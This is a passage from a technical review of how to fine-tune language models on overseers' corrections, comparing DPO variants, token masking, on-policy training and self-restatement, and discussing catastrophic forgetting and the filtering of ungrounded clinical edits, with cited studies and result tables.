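SFT on the final versions did not improve the model, even though the researchers thought these versions were often better than anything the model produced directly. With only 277 examples, this is weak evidence about SFT in general, but it agrees with the CLAIR result that SFT on revised answers helps little. In both cases, the model improved only after training on comparisons.

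Different training objectives worked best in the two studies. APO-zero worked best on CLAIR, while APO-down made the model worse. CH-Wang and colleagues tried four objectives for each kind of pair and found that APO-down did best on validation data for all the edited pairs. They applied it after SFT on the final versions, and their edits came from the model itself, so the better answers may have been only slightly better than its usual output. Given these results, a developer can't assume that APO-zero is right for every set of corrections.

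### When near-identical pairs break DPO

DPO sometimes failed outright on the stepwise pairs, with what CH-Wang and colleagues describe as catastrophic degeneration. A small edit can make this possible because the opening that both answers share adds the same amount to each answer's gain, so it cancels out of the loss. Suppose that training halves the probability of each of the first 12 words of the pasta answer. Both answers lose 8.3 nats, but the gap between their gains doesn't change, and neither does the loss. Since DPO doesn't train those words directly, nothing in the loss stops updates to other words from making them less likely. The model can therefore lose the ability to write text that the overseer kept because it was good.

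Pal and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2024 called DPO-Positive, which *Rethinking DPO* describes. It adds a penalty when the better answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

loss = −ln σ(r of better answer − r of worse answer − λ × max(0, −r of better answer))

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, which covers the whole text, so the shared opening no longer cancels out. In the pasta example at β = 0.1, losing 8.3 nats would subtract 0.83 × λ inside the brackets and raise the loss. *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a Polish language model trained with DPO-Positive, says that earlier studies found the method better than DPO, particularly when the two answers differ by only a few edits.

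However, the penalty in DPO-Positive only sets a floor at the correction's original probability, which is tiny if the correction was improbable. *Rethinking DPO* points out that above the floor the objective is ordinary DPO, which the model can still satisfy by making the worse answer very rare. DPO-Positive can therefore stop a model from unlearning the text around a minimal edit, but it doesn't ensure that a full rewrite will become common. Adding an SFT term does push the correction's probability up. At common settings, that term pushes on the better answer at least ten times as strongly as DPO does, so the combination behaves largely like SFT on the correction.

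*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), which teaches models new words, reports the same failure. DPO made both answers less likely until the model's text became incoherent. Training became much more stable after the researchers switched to APO-up, a version of APO that adds a reward for raising the better answer above its original probability. Small edits may not be the cause, though, since Razin and colleagues found that the number of edits did not predict the fall in probability.

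Zhu and colleagues tested DPO-Positive on a model with 4 billion parameters and found little benefit. With it, the model fixed 72 per cent of unfamiliar kinds of bug, compared with 79 per cent for DPO, though its repairs were smaller. When they trained only a small set of added parameters, DPO-Positive reached 78 per cent. But each training example paired the model's smallest working repair with its largest, so the two answers were far from identical, and the test doesn't show whether DPO-Positive helps with minimal edits.

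### Training only on the changed words

A developer can also avoid the comparison and apply the loss only to the overseer's words. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, using Qwen3-32B, which is four times the size of the models in CLAIR and in CH-Wang and colleagues' study. They trained it to follow instructions about its reasoning, such as to reason in Chinese or without commas. An editor that combined simple scripts with GPT-5 found the first violation and changed as little as possible to correct it. The model then continued from the corrected text, and the editor checked again, up to ten times. The edits averaged fewer than two tokens each.

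In the offline version, the researchers collected all the edits in advance. In the online version, they kept collecting edits on the latest model's mistakes, which is close to DAgger. They compared the two versions with SFT on every word of the same edited texts and with SFT on complete answers by GPT-5. The figures are percentages.

| Training | Obeys trained instructions | Obeys new kinds of instruction | Olympiad mathematics |
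|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| SFT on whole edited texts | 40 | 5 | 61 |
| SFT on GPT-5's answers | 92 | 63 | 43 |
| Changed words only, offline | 87 | 68 | 57 |
| Changed words only, online | 97 | 34 | 59 |

The second and fourth rows use the same texts. Restricting the loss to the changed words more than doubled obedience, because SFT on the whole text trains almost entirely on words the model had written itself. This is the clearest evidence that training on minimal edits requires an objective that singles out the change.

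Training on complete answers by GPT-5 improved the model's obedience nearly as much as training on edits, but lowered its mathematics score by 18 points. A second model, Nemotron, obeyed the trained instructions 90 per cent of the time after training on complete answers, compared with 79 per cent for offline edits and 96 per cent for online edits. Small edits therefore had a consistent advantage over full answers only when the editor kept up with the model's current mistakes. However, after online training the model obeyed new kinds of instruction only half as often as after offline training.

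Yakovleva and colleagues applied a KL penalty to the text the model wrote after each edit, but not to the edit itself. Without the penalty, offline training still reached 85 per cent on the trained instructions, but obedience to new kinds of instruction fell from 68 to 30 per cent. A developer can therefore penalise distance from the reference model without holding back the correction, by excluding the edit from the penalty.

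The sampling problem affected GRPO, a reward-based training method. The untrained model never wrote its reasoning in JSON, so GRPO had no successes to reward and the success rate stayed at zero. Training on offline edits raised it to 75 per cent.

Most of these instructions concern the form of the reasoning, but in a further experiment the editor also corrected its substance. The model had to draft an answer, review it against a requirement, such as avoiding a certain word, and revise it if necessary. The editor fixed reviews that missed a violation. After online training, the model followed this procedure in 92 per cent of answers, up from zero, but it flagged and revised only 18 per cent of the 631 drafts that broke a requirement.

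### Size, authorship or both

Of the comparisons so far, the training experiments by Zhu and colleagues come closest to varying authorship while keeping the size of the correction nearly constant. They fine-tuned a model to repair programs with planted bugs. After SFT on the exact reversals of those bugs, the model fixed 93 per cent of new bugs of the same kinds but only 46 per cent of unfamiliar kinds. After SFT on its own working repairs, using the three smallest for each program, it fixed 78 per cent of both. The reversals were smaller than the model's repairs, so if small size were enough, they should have done better on unfamiliar bugs too. The task differs from correcting a model's answer because the faulty program was supplied in the prompt, not written by the model.

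| Comparison | Size of the correction | Who writes the new words | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues: revised or fresh answers | Varies | GPT-4 Turbo in both | Fresh answers keep none of the model's text |
| CH-Wang and colleagues: first edit or all edits | Varies | The model in both | Number of faults fixed |
| Misra and colleagues: weak or strong editor | Varies | The same editor in both | Number of preferences applied |
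| Yakovleva and colleagues: changed words or whole edited text | Same | Same | Words that the loss covers |
| Yakovleva and colleagues: edits or GPT-5's answers | Varies | Editor and model, or GPT-5 alone | Loss, and the text under the KL penalty |
| Zhu and colleagues: bug reversals or the model's repairs | Varies slightly | A program or the model | Number of targets per program |

The first three rows vary the size of the correction but not who makes it. In the first, however, the share of the overseer's words in the answer also rises with size, and in the second and third, the smaller correction leaves faults in place. The fifth row varies both size and authorship, and the last varies mainly authorship. To separate the effects of size and authorship, researchers would need the overseer and the model each to correct the same faults twice, once with small edits and once with a fresh answer.

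## What it costs to train on a correction as written

Training a model to reproduce an overseer's text can damage its existing abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. When Yakovleva and colleagues trained a model on GPT-5's complete answers, the model followed instructions far more often, but its mathematics score fell by 18 points. The overseer's text may also contain facts that were available to the overseer but not to the model. A model trained on enough of these learns to supply such facts even when it has to invent them.

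### Learning from another model's answers

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. For each task they compared SFT with GRPO, which used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. The SFT targets in mathematics and chemistry were correct solutions by stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, so they resemble full rewrites by an AI overseer. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, following instructions and programming. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can, then checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

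GRPO and SFT both have settings that trade learning against forgetting, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. With GRPO, scores on the old benchmarks barely changed as the new skill improved. With SFT they fell, most sharply in mathematics, where even a small improvement in the new skill came with a substantial drop in the old scores. The researchers repeated the chemistry SFT on versions of the model with 7 and 14 billion parameters and found the same trade-off.

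*Retaining by Doing* reports a similar pattern in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Its SFT targets were correct answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers trained each model on one of three tasks: following instructions, general-knowledge questions, or Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. They then measured the average loss of accuracy on the other two tasks, on competition mathematics, and on two safety tests. The table gives the results for the larger models in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

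| Model and task | SFT, gain on task | SFT, loss elsewhere | GRPO, gain on task | GRPO, loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
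| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT taught instruction-following better than GRPO did, but it did much more damage to the model's other abilities, including ordinary conversation. Before training, the Llama model in the table won 41.6 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 on a chat benchmark. After SFT on Countdown it won none, and after GRPO on the same task it won 42.0 per cent. Every SFT target had passed a correctness check, so wrong answers in the data can't explain the loss.

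### What changed when only the text changed

SFT and GRPO train on text from different sources, but GRPO also makes wrong answers less likely, and developers often add a KL penalty to it. Both teams tried to separate the effects of these differences.

On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues tested a method that trains only on the model's own correct answers, sampled afresh during training. Models trained this way forgot about as little as those trained with GRPO, even though the method never trains against wrong answers. They also tested a method that contrasts other models' correct and incorrect answers, and it behaved like SFT. In *Retaining by Doing*, removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler on-policy algorithm, usually learned less than those trained with GRPO but also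 forgot little.

The most direct test used a toy problem in which a small network labels pictures of digits. Any even label counts as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd one, so many solutions are equally good. Shenfeld and colleagues ran SFT on the correct labels closest to what the network already tended to output. The network forgot less than it did with RL. In a further test, SFT on the output of an RL-trained model matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. SFT is therefore not inherently destructive, and most of its difference from RL comes from the data it trains on.

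The pasta question shows why a model's own samples keep it close to where it started. Suppose every answer that cites pressure earns a reward of 1 and every other answer 0. Take the reference model's answers, discard those that don't cite pressure, and keep the rest in their original proportions. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions that always earn the reward, this one has the smallest KL(trained‖reference). Its distance is

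−ln(share of reference answers that cite pressure)

which is 2.3 nats if the share is one in ten. A model that always gave the overseer's full rewrite would earn the reward just as reliably, but it would be 77.9 nats away. On-policy training moves towards the first solution because each step reweights what the model already says. SFT on the rewrite moves towards the second.

The proof that on-policy training ends at the nearest solution relies on assumptions that neural networks don't fully meet. *Retaining by Doing* also simulates the model as a curve with two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Reinforcement learning moved the second peak to its target and left the first almost intact, but forgetting set in as the target moved further away. A correction that the model is unlikely to produce itself may well be such a distant target.

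In *Retaining by Doing*, SFT on the starting model's own correct answers did a great deal of harm, though by the same reasoning it should have done little. After learning general-knowledge questions this way, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost after training on the 70-billion-parameter model's answers. This may be because the researchers sampled only five answers per question and trained on them twice, so SFT pulled the model towards those few texts instead of the full range of its correct answers. Even a model that always repeated its own original pasta answer would be 17.3 nats from its starting point. When the researchers sampled new answers before each pass, SFT on Qwen models reached at least comparable accuracy with little or no forgetting.

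### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

Nobody can list everything a model might forget, so a warning sign that needs only the new task would be useful. Shenfeld and colleagues propose KL(reference‖trained), measured on the new task's prompts. In the toy problem, a curve based on this quantity explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting across methods and settings, while measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained 34 to 58 per cent. In the language models, the KL-based curve explained 71 per cent.

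The proof about on-policy training concerns KL in the other direction, KL(trained‖reference), which explained 93 per cent in the toy problem. The two KL values often rise together, but the proof doesn't explain why a large shift on one task should damage another. Shenfeld and colleagues say that they have no mechanism for this and that the pattern may not hold for much larger models.

*Retaining by Doing* found a looser relationship. Across its smaller models, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a straight-line fit would account for about 27 per cent of the variation. For Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO on Countdown produced a higher KL than SFT on instructions, 70.6 against 61.1, but caused no loss elsewhere, while SFT caused a loss of 26.2 points. Comparing totals across tasks may be unfair because some tasks call for longer answers, but a lower KL can come with more forgetting within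 a single task too. When that model learned general-knowledge questions, SFT on its own answers gave a smaller KL than SFT on the larger model's answers, 39.3 against 48.4, and caused more forgetting.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) later challenged Shenfeld and colleagues. In its experiment, the RL-trained model kept more of its earlier abilities than the SFT model, despite a larger KL from the original model. It also kept 68 per cent of the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that the original model had relied on for science questions, while the SFT model kept 52 per cent. This is weak evidence against Shenfeld and colleagues, because it covers one model with 3 billion parameters and measures KL on the old benchmarks instead of the new task. The RL run also started from the SFT model, so the experiment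 doesn't compare RL and SFT from the same starting point.

Fine-tuning can make a model forget its safety training. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained five models to respond safely, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics with a wide range of settings. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as the KL per token grew, and helpfulness nearly collapsed at around 0.3. Larger models lost less, unlike in Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry test. KL on the new task is therefore worth watching, but a low value doesn't rule out forgetting. A developer who trains on corrections about boiling points should still check whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

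None of these studies used corrections of the model's own drafts. The closest evidence is an experiment by Yakovleva and colleagues, in which the model lost much less mathematical ability when trained on minimal edits than when trained on full answers.

### Leaving out the surprising words

If improbable text causes the damage, a developer could exclude its most improbable tokens from the loss. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) call this selective token masking in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*. Before training, the model scores every token of the target text, and the loss then omits those with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4). The omitted tokens stay in the context for predicting later tokens. This threshold excludes about 20 to 24 per cent of tokens.

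The researchers fine-tuned models on reference solutions to programming or competition mathematics problems, then tested them on the trained task and several others. The figures are percentage changes from each model's original score.

| Model and training task | Whole text, trained task | Whole text, other tasks | Masked text, trained task | Masked text, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, programming | −21.8 | −38.2 | 0.0 | +0.4 |
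| Gemma 2 2B, mathematics | −22.8 | −36.7 | +7.8 | −2.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, programming | −2.2 | −34.7 | +3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | −17.8 | −14.1 | +6.4 | −0.3 |

Masking removed almost all of the forgetting. SFT on the models' own correct answers did far less harm than SFT on the reference solutions, and for Llama it caused no forgetting. This result seems to conflict with the large losses in *Retaining by Doing*. Wu and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters and itself limits forgetting, and they sampled 32 answers per problem instead of five. Either difference could explain the gap.

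The improvements on the trained tasks are harder to interpret. Training on the whole text made the models worse even at the task they were trained on. Much of the benefit of masking therefore comes from avoiding that damage. The models could already solve many of these problems, and a relative improvement of 8 per cent or less doesn't show that they learned anything the omitted tokens contained.

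Masking is a poor fit for corrections because they are meant to supply what the model would not have written. In the minimal edit of the pasta answer, only "pressure" has a probability below 0.4, so the mask removes only that word. The model then trains on its own words plus "lower", which is easy to guess. In the full rewrite, according to the more detailed figures, the mask removes 24 of the 26 words and leaves "longer" and "cook".

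Yakovleva and colleagues instead trained only on the changed words. Their results suggest that a few surprising tokens needn't do much harm, at least with a KL penalty on the text that follows them. The harm probably comes from many incidental ones, such as "spaghetti" and "up high", which pull the model towards another writer's habits.

In a minimal edit, the overseer marks the surprising words that matter, so a developer could exempt them from the mask. A full rewrite doesn't mark them, so the mask drops the necessary word "thinner" along with the unnecessary "spaghetti".

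### Corrections that a model should not learn

Forgetting damages abilities unrelated to the correction. A model can also get worse by learning the correction itself, for example if it learns to tell every user that their water boils at 92 °C.

Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied the problem in medicine, where AI systems draft notes for clinicians to edit. A clinician may add a recent laboratory result or something a colleague said in the corridor. If the model's input contained neither, training on the edited note teaches it to write plausible results it has never seen.

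The researchers examined 30,000 notes from a commercial product that drafts records of medical visits, and estimated that 45.6 per cent contained at least one edit the input didn't support. An automatic tagger flagged 57 per cent of the notes, and one of the researchers reviewed 20 and confirmed 80 per cent. The estimate is the product of those two percentages. With a sample of only 20, the confirmed share could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent, which would put the estimate between about a third and a half. The estimate also leaves out any notes the tagger missed.

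They sort edits along three lines, treating all changes made for a single reason as one edit:

- Clinical edits change the medical content, for example by correcting an error, adding an omission or adjusting how certain a statement sounds. Non-clinical edits change only the format or style.
- A clinical edit is grounded if the model's input supports it. Replacing "antibiotics" with "vancomycin" is grounded if the earlier notes name the drug, and ungrounded if they don't.
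- Global edits are ones that most clinicians would make. Personal edits reflect one clinician's preferences, such as bullet points instead of paragraphs.

An ungrounded edit may be true, and the clinician was right to make it because it improved the note. It is unsuitable only as a training target, because nothing in the input would lead the model to make the same edit.

### Training on raw and filtered clinical edits

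No public collection of real edits exists, so Jeong and colleagues built a partly synthetic one from hospital records. Three small models summarised patients' stays from the notes available before discharge. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the summary a clinician had written, first in content and then in style, so every added fact came from a clinician. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of the edits and judged all of them reasonable. But the edits were large, and the average draft by Gemma-3-4B grew from 192 words to 369.

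The researchers ran SFT on the edited summaries, with no KL penalty. They also ran it on filtered versions, in which GPT-5.5 found the ungrounded edits and restored the model's original text. The table shows three scores from 0 to 1. Agreement is MEDCON, which compares the medical terms in the model's summary with those in the clinician's. Support is the share of the summary's claims that the earlier notes back up. Accuracy is a rating of the whole summary against those notes.

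| Training data | Gemma, agreement | Gemma, support | Gemma, accuracy | Qwen 7B, agreement | Qwen 7B, support | Qwen 7B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.229 | 0.864 | 0.330 | 0.253 | 0.900 | 0.599 |
| All edits | 0.359 | 0.799 | 0.286 | 0.380 | 0.753 | 0.236 |
| Ungrounded edits removed by GPT-5.5 | 0.355 | 0.876 | 0.541 | 0.371 | 0.880 | 0.580 |
| Ungrounded edits removed by Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.357 | 0.851 | 0.420 | 0.373 | 0.835 | 0.463 |

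Training on all the edits made the summaries more like clinicians' summaries but less well supported by the patients' records. A developer who measured only agreement with clinicians would have seen a success. Filtering out ungrounded edits kept nearly all of the improvement in agreement and restored most or all of the lost support. Filtering with Claude Opus 4.8 did this less completely than filtering with GPT-5.5, so the result depends on how well the filter recognises ungrounded edits.

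In a further test with Qwen, the researchers removed 30, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the ungrounded edits. Accuracy rose at every step, from 0.236 to 0.580, while agreement stayed between 0.371 and 0.382. The steady rise in accuracy is good evidence that the ungrounded edits caused the harm. The flat agreement score is less informative because the researchers had removed unsupported claims from the clinicians' summaries used to measure it, so a model could gain little by guessing such claims.

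Removing personal edits as well improved groundedness for Qwen and Llama but lowered their agreement with clinicians. This filter probably discarded some useful corrections, because the tagger matched experts on only 52 per cent of its judgements about which edits were personal, compared with at least 75 per cent for the other two distinctions.

Nurse practitioners also compared the trained models' summaries with the untrained models' for ten hospital stays. After training on all edits, the trained model's summary was worse grounded in eight cases and better in two. After training on grounded edits only, it was better in three, equal in six and worse in one. With both filters, it was better in five, equal in one and worse in four. Ten cases are too few to choose between the filters, but they support the finding that training on unfiltered edits did harm.

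The synthetic data may exaggerate how much harm to expect in practice. The tagger counted about seven ungrounded edits in each edited version of Llama's drafts, whereas an estimated half, or slightly fewer, of the commercial product's notes contained any. The hospital database also lacks some records that the clinicians had, so some edits may look ungrounded only because the supporting note is missing. But the simulation doesn't fully explain the problem, because SFT on the clinicians' own summaries, which GPT-5.5 had not altered, also made all three models less faithful to the records.

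For a summary, the right test is whether the input supports the fact. That test is too strict for the pasta question, because its prompt doesn't contain the physics either. A developer could instead ask whether the correction would be true for everyone who might send the same prompt.

A filter based on surprise can't replace either test. If the model assigns a higher probability to "92 °C" than to "pressure", a filter that removes the most surprising words first will discard the sound correction, "pressure", before the unsound one.

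## Restating the correction in the model's own words

SFT on a correction teaches the model the overseer's habits of phrasing along with the correction's content, and those habits probably cause much of the damage. A developer can try to separate the two by having the model restate the correction in its own words, then training on the restatement. Machine translation researchers faced a harder version of this problem in the 2000s, when their systems often could not produce the human translations in the training data.

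### When the reference was out of reach

Many translation systems of that period cut the source sentence into phrases, looked up each one in a table of phrase pairs and put the results in order, moving phrases only a limited distance. If a human translator had phrased a sentence freely, the system might be unable to build that translation from the table. Training raised the score of a target translation above that of the system's current output, so researchers had to choose another target when they couldn't use the human translation.

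*An End-to-End Discriminative Approach to Machine Translation* (Liang, Bouchard-Côté and colleagues, 2006) compared three strategies for updating a translation system. Bold updating trained the system toward the human reference translation and skipped any sentence whose reference the system couldn't produce. Local updating trained it toward whichever of its own best candidates was closest to the reference, as measured by BLEU, a score for shared words and short phrases. Hybrid updating used bold updating where possible and local updating elsewhere.

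The training data consisted of 5,000 French–English sentence pairs. The system could produce the reference translation for 1,601 of them when it was allowed to swap neighbouring phrases. On new sentences, local updating scored 34.7 BLEU, compared with 33.5 for bold and 33.6 for hybrid updating. Hybrid updating used all 5,000 pairs, so a shortage of data can't explain the difference. When the system had to keep phrases in their original order, the three strategies scored within 0.3 points of one another.

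Liang and colleagues blamed how the system reached the reference translation. In one example, it translated *voté sur demande d'urgence* as "vote on a request for urgent procedure" by matching the French apostrophe with the English word "a". The output was right, but the update reinforced a nonsensical phrase pair.

Arun and Koehn got a similar result for Czech–English in *Online Learning Methods For Discriminative Training of Phrase Based Statistical Machine Translation* (2007). Their aggressive targets were the translations closest to the references that a search before training could find. These targets matched the references better than local targets did, but models trained on them scored about 25 BLEU points, compared with 27 for models trained on the local ones. The aggressive targets were also shorter, and the models learned to write shorter translations, which may account for part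 of the gap.

In 2012 David Chiang described a compromise, the "hope" translation, which does well both under the current model and in comparison with the reference. For a language model with a KL penalty, the equivalent target is the text y with the highest value of

ln π_ref(y|x) + r(x,y)/β

This is also the most probable text at the optimum of penalised training. In the pasta example, if an answer earns a reward of 1 for citing pressure and 0 otherwise, and β = 0.1, the minimal edit scores highest at −9.7, compared with −17.3 for the model's original answer and −67.9 for the full rewrite. The best target makes the overseer's point in wording that is already probable under the model.

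Yu, Huang and colleagues (2013) replied in *Max-Violation Perceptron and Forced Decoding for Scalable MT Training* that the exact reference was a good target and that search errors had spoiled the earlier experiments. A phrase-based system builds its translation step by step and keeps only the most promising partial versions, so it can drop the opening of the reference even when the complete reference would have scored highest. An update at the end of the sentence then has no mistake to correct and can reinforce the error. In their Chinese–English tests, more than half of the updates made at the end of the sentence had this fault, even when the system kept 30 partial translations at each step.

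Yu and colleagues moved the update to the point where the reference's score had fallen furthest behind. Training towards the exact reference then beat the standard tuning method by 2.0 BLEU points on Chinese–English test sentences and 1.1 on Spanish–English. But they trained only on references that the system could produce. These covered 32 per cent of sentences in the larger Chinese–English collection but only 13 per cent of words, because short sentences are easier to produce exactly. Adding the openings of other sentences, where the system could produce them, raised coverage to 67 per cent of sentences and 33 per cent of words.

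The experiment shows that exact wording can be a good target when the system can reach it, but not what to do when it can't. Yu and colleagues saw filtering out unreachable translations as an advantage, since reachable ones tend to be more literal and of higher quality. For an overseer's corrections, the same filter would be a serious drawback because it would discard those that differ most from what the model would write.

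### From a correction to a restatement

No correction is strictly out of reach for a language model, but the developer still has to choose between the overseer's text and something closer to the model's own. Restating usually takes four steps:

1. The developer puts the question, the model's answer and the correction into a prompt and asks the model to answer again in its own words.
2. The model samples several restatements.
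3. A program, another model or the overseer discards the restatements that have lost the correction's content.
4. The developer trains the model on a restatement that passed, with only the original question in the prompt.

After seeing the full rewrite of the pasta answer, the model might produce this:

> Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because air pressure falls with height. That is why pasta takes longer to cook at altitude.

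Suppose that, without the correction in the prompt, the model gives "pressure" a probability of 0.05 and each of the other 24 words 0.5. The total log-probability is −19.6 nats, compared with −77.9 for the full rewrite. The word "pressure" must remain as surprising as before because it is the correction. The total is closer to zero because the restatement avoids the surprising words "spaghetti" and "up high".

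Restating also addresses the sampling problem. A model that almost never cites pressure unaided should do so within a few samples when the correction is in the prompt. Ideally, the restatements would match the rare answers in which the unaided model cites pressure, because training on those changes the model least. In practice, they only approximate those answers, since having the correction in the prompt can also change how the model writes.

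Other methods closely resemble this procedure. CH-Wang and colleagues had a model revise passages that people had marked in its answers. A self-teacher uses a similar prompt but trains the model on predictions instead of a finished text.

### Learning to program from written feedback

An early version used explanations of what was wrong instead of replacement texts. In *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) worked with a 6.1-billion-parameter programming model and MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. They picked problems the model had failed in all 30 attempts. For each problem, a person chose one faulty program, explained how to fix it and wrote a repair that changed as little as possible.

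The untrained model was bad at using this help. Given one worked example, it repaired a program in 2.0 per cent of attempts with the right explanation and 0.4 per cent with an unrelated one. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a second copy on 44 human repairs, which raised the rate to 19 per cent. This copy then tried 128 further problems 30 times each. For 78 of them, at least one repair passed all the tests, and the researchers trained the original model on one such repair per problem. The table gives percentage success rates on 100 other problems.

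| Training targets | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 59 |
| MBPP's own solutions | 22 | 63 |
| Human repairs | 33 | 68 |
| The second copy's repairs, from human feedback | 36 | 68 |
| InstructGPT's repairs, from its own feedback | 19–25 | 55–59 |

The abstract highlights the rise from 22 to 36 per cent, but the 22 per cent comes from a model that training had made worse at single attempts. Compared with no training, the improvement is 10 points. The lead over human repairs is only 3 points and disappears with ten attempts. This small lead is unsurprising, since the human repairs were small edits that kept most of the model's own program. MBPP's solutions, like a full rewrite, keep nothing from the model's attempts, and they did much worse as training targets for the same problems.

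Chen and colleagues also found more programs with very high perplexity among MBPP's solutions than among the repairs, which fits an explanation based on familiarity. But the repairs also addressed the model's own mistakes, which could have helped regardless of style.

They tried the same idea on summaries of Reddit posts, training GPT-3 with 5,000 pieces of feedback. Judges preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 31.3 per cent of the time, compared with 28.9 per cent when GPT-3 was trained on human summaries instead. Each figure has a margin of error of 1.7 points. The lead is small, but one would have expected the human summaries to be the better training targets, since they were generally better than the restated ones.

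### Does familiar phrasing train better?

In the programming experiment, a repair and an independent solution may differ in method as well as style. Ren and colleagues came closer to isolating style by running SFT separately on more familiar and less familiar versions of the same answers. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 wrote and paraphrased the answers, which covered 1,000 questions each in school mathematics, algebra and common sense.

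Two authors, two models and three subjects gave 12 comparisons. Training on the familiar version led to higher accuracy in all of them, by between 0.1 and 10.7 percentage points and by 4.7 on average. On algebra, for example, Mistral-7B reached 30.3 per cent after training on GPT-4's familiar answers and 23.1 per cent after training on the unfamiliar ones.

The test may exaggerate the effect of familiarity. All six scores for Claude's familiar versions are identical to those for its original answers, which suggests that the familiar set was the originals and the unfamiliar set was the paraphrases. Besides being less familiar, the paraphrases may be clumsier than the originals or contain new errors.

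Ren and colleagues also had Mistral restate human solutions, giving it two of its own correct answers as examples of its style. They kept the restatements whose final answer was right. For comparison, they trained on correct answers that Mistral had found without help. All figures are percentages.

| | School mathematics | Algebra | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after training on human solutions | 43.4 | 20.6 | 68.0 |
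| Accuracy after training on restated solutions | 51.0 | 19.6 | 69.0 |
| Accuracy after training on Mistral's own correct answers | 44.9 | 25.7 | 58.6 |
| Restatements that passed the check | 73.7 | 24.0 | 91.2 |

Restated solutions did better than the originals in two subjects, even though there were fewer of them. In algebra, where only 240 restatements passed, they did slightly worse than all 1,000 human solutions but better than the human solutions to the same 240 problems, which led to a score of 17.4 per cent. No advanced model wrote any of this text, so the quality of an advanced model's writing can't explain the improvement. The approach required a model that could follow the instruction, and Ren and colleagues didn't try it on Llama 2 13B, which they judged not capable enough.

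A developer can also choose, from existing answers, those most familiar to the model. In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) collected several answers to each question from different models and trained on whichever was most probable under the model they were training. Llama 3.1 8B trained this way averaged 41.5 per cent on programming and mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 38.8 per cent when trained only on answers from the strongest model in the pool, which has 405 billion parameters, and 31.7 per cent when trained on three times as many answers chosen at random. The answers differ in content, though, so the gain may come as much from easier methods of solution as from familiar wording.

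The same study shows that familiarity isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, had it write solutions, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.4 per cent after this training, compared with 36.8 per cent after training on the original dataset. The researchers attributed the lower score to a lack of variety. Restatements could have a similar problem if a fixed prompt makes them all sound alike, but each one at least contains something from outside the model.

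### Restating whole datasets

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, applied restating to 48,000 mathematics problems with expert solutions. The model first tried each problem ten times, and the researchers used a correct attempt as the training target if there was one. Otherwise, they showed the model the expert's solution and asked it to solve the problem "in your own way, not by copying", again ten times. They used the expert's text as the target only if every restatement had a wrong answer.

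They tested the data with plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and with dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model currently gives that token. The figures are percentages averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| SFT, expert solutions | 23.2 | 11.4 |
| SFT, rewritten data | 30.3 | 19.1 |
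| DFT, expert solutions | 36.6 | 22.5 |
| DFT, rewritten data | 42.0 | 24.1 |

Rewriting helped in every case, and for Llama it turned a drop in performance into an improvement. DFT helped more, but it is less suited to corrections because it scales the training signal for each word by the word's current probability. In the minimal edit of the pasta answer, "pressure" has a probability of one twentieth, so DFT would reduce its training signal to a twentieth. This matters less for mathematical solutions, which have many steps from which the model can learn a method without learning any one improbable word.

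Much of the benefit may come from the problems the model solved on its own. Qwen solved 60 per cent of the problems without seeing the expert's solution and restated the solution to another 24 per cent. When the researchers replaced the expert's text only with the self-solved answers, DFT's average rose from 36.6 to 38.8 per cent. Using only the restatements raised it to 38.4, and using both raised it to 42.0, so restating helped even though it changed only a quarter of the data.

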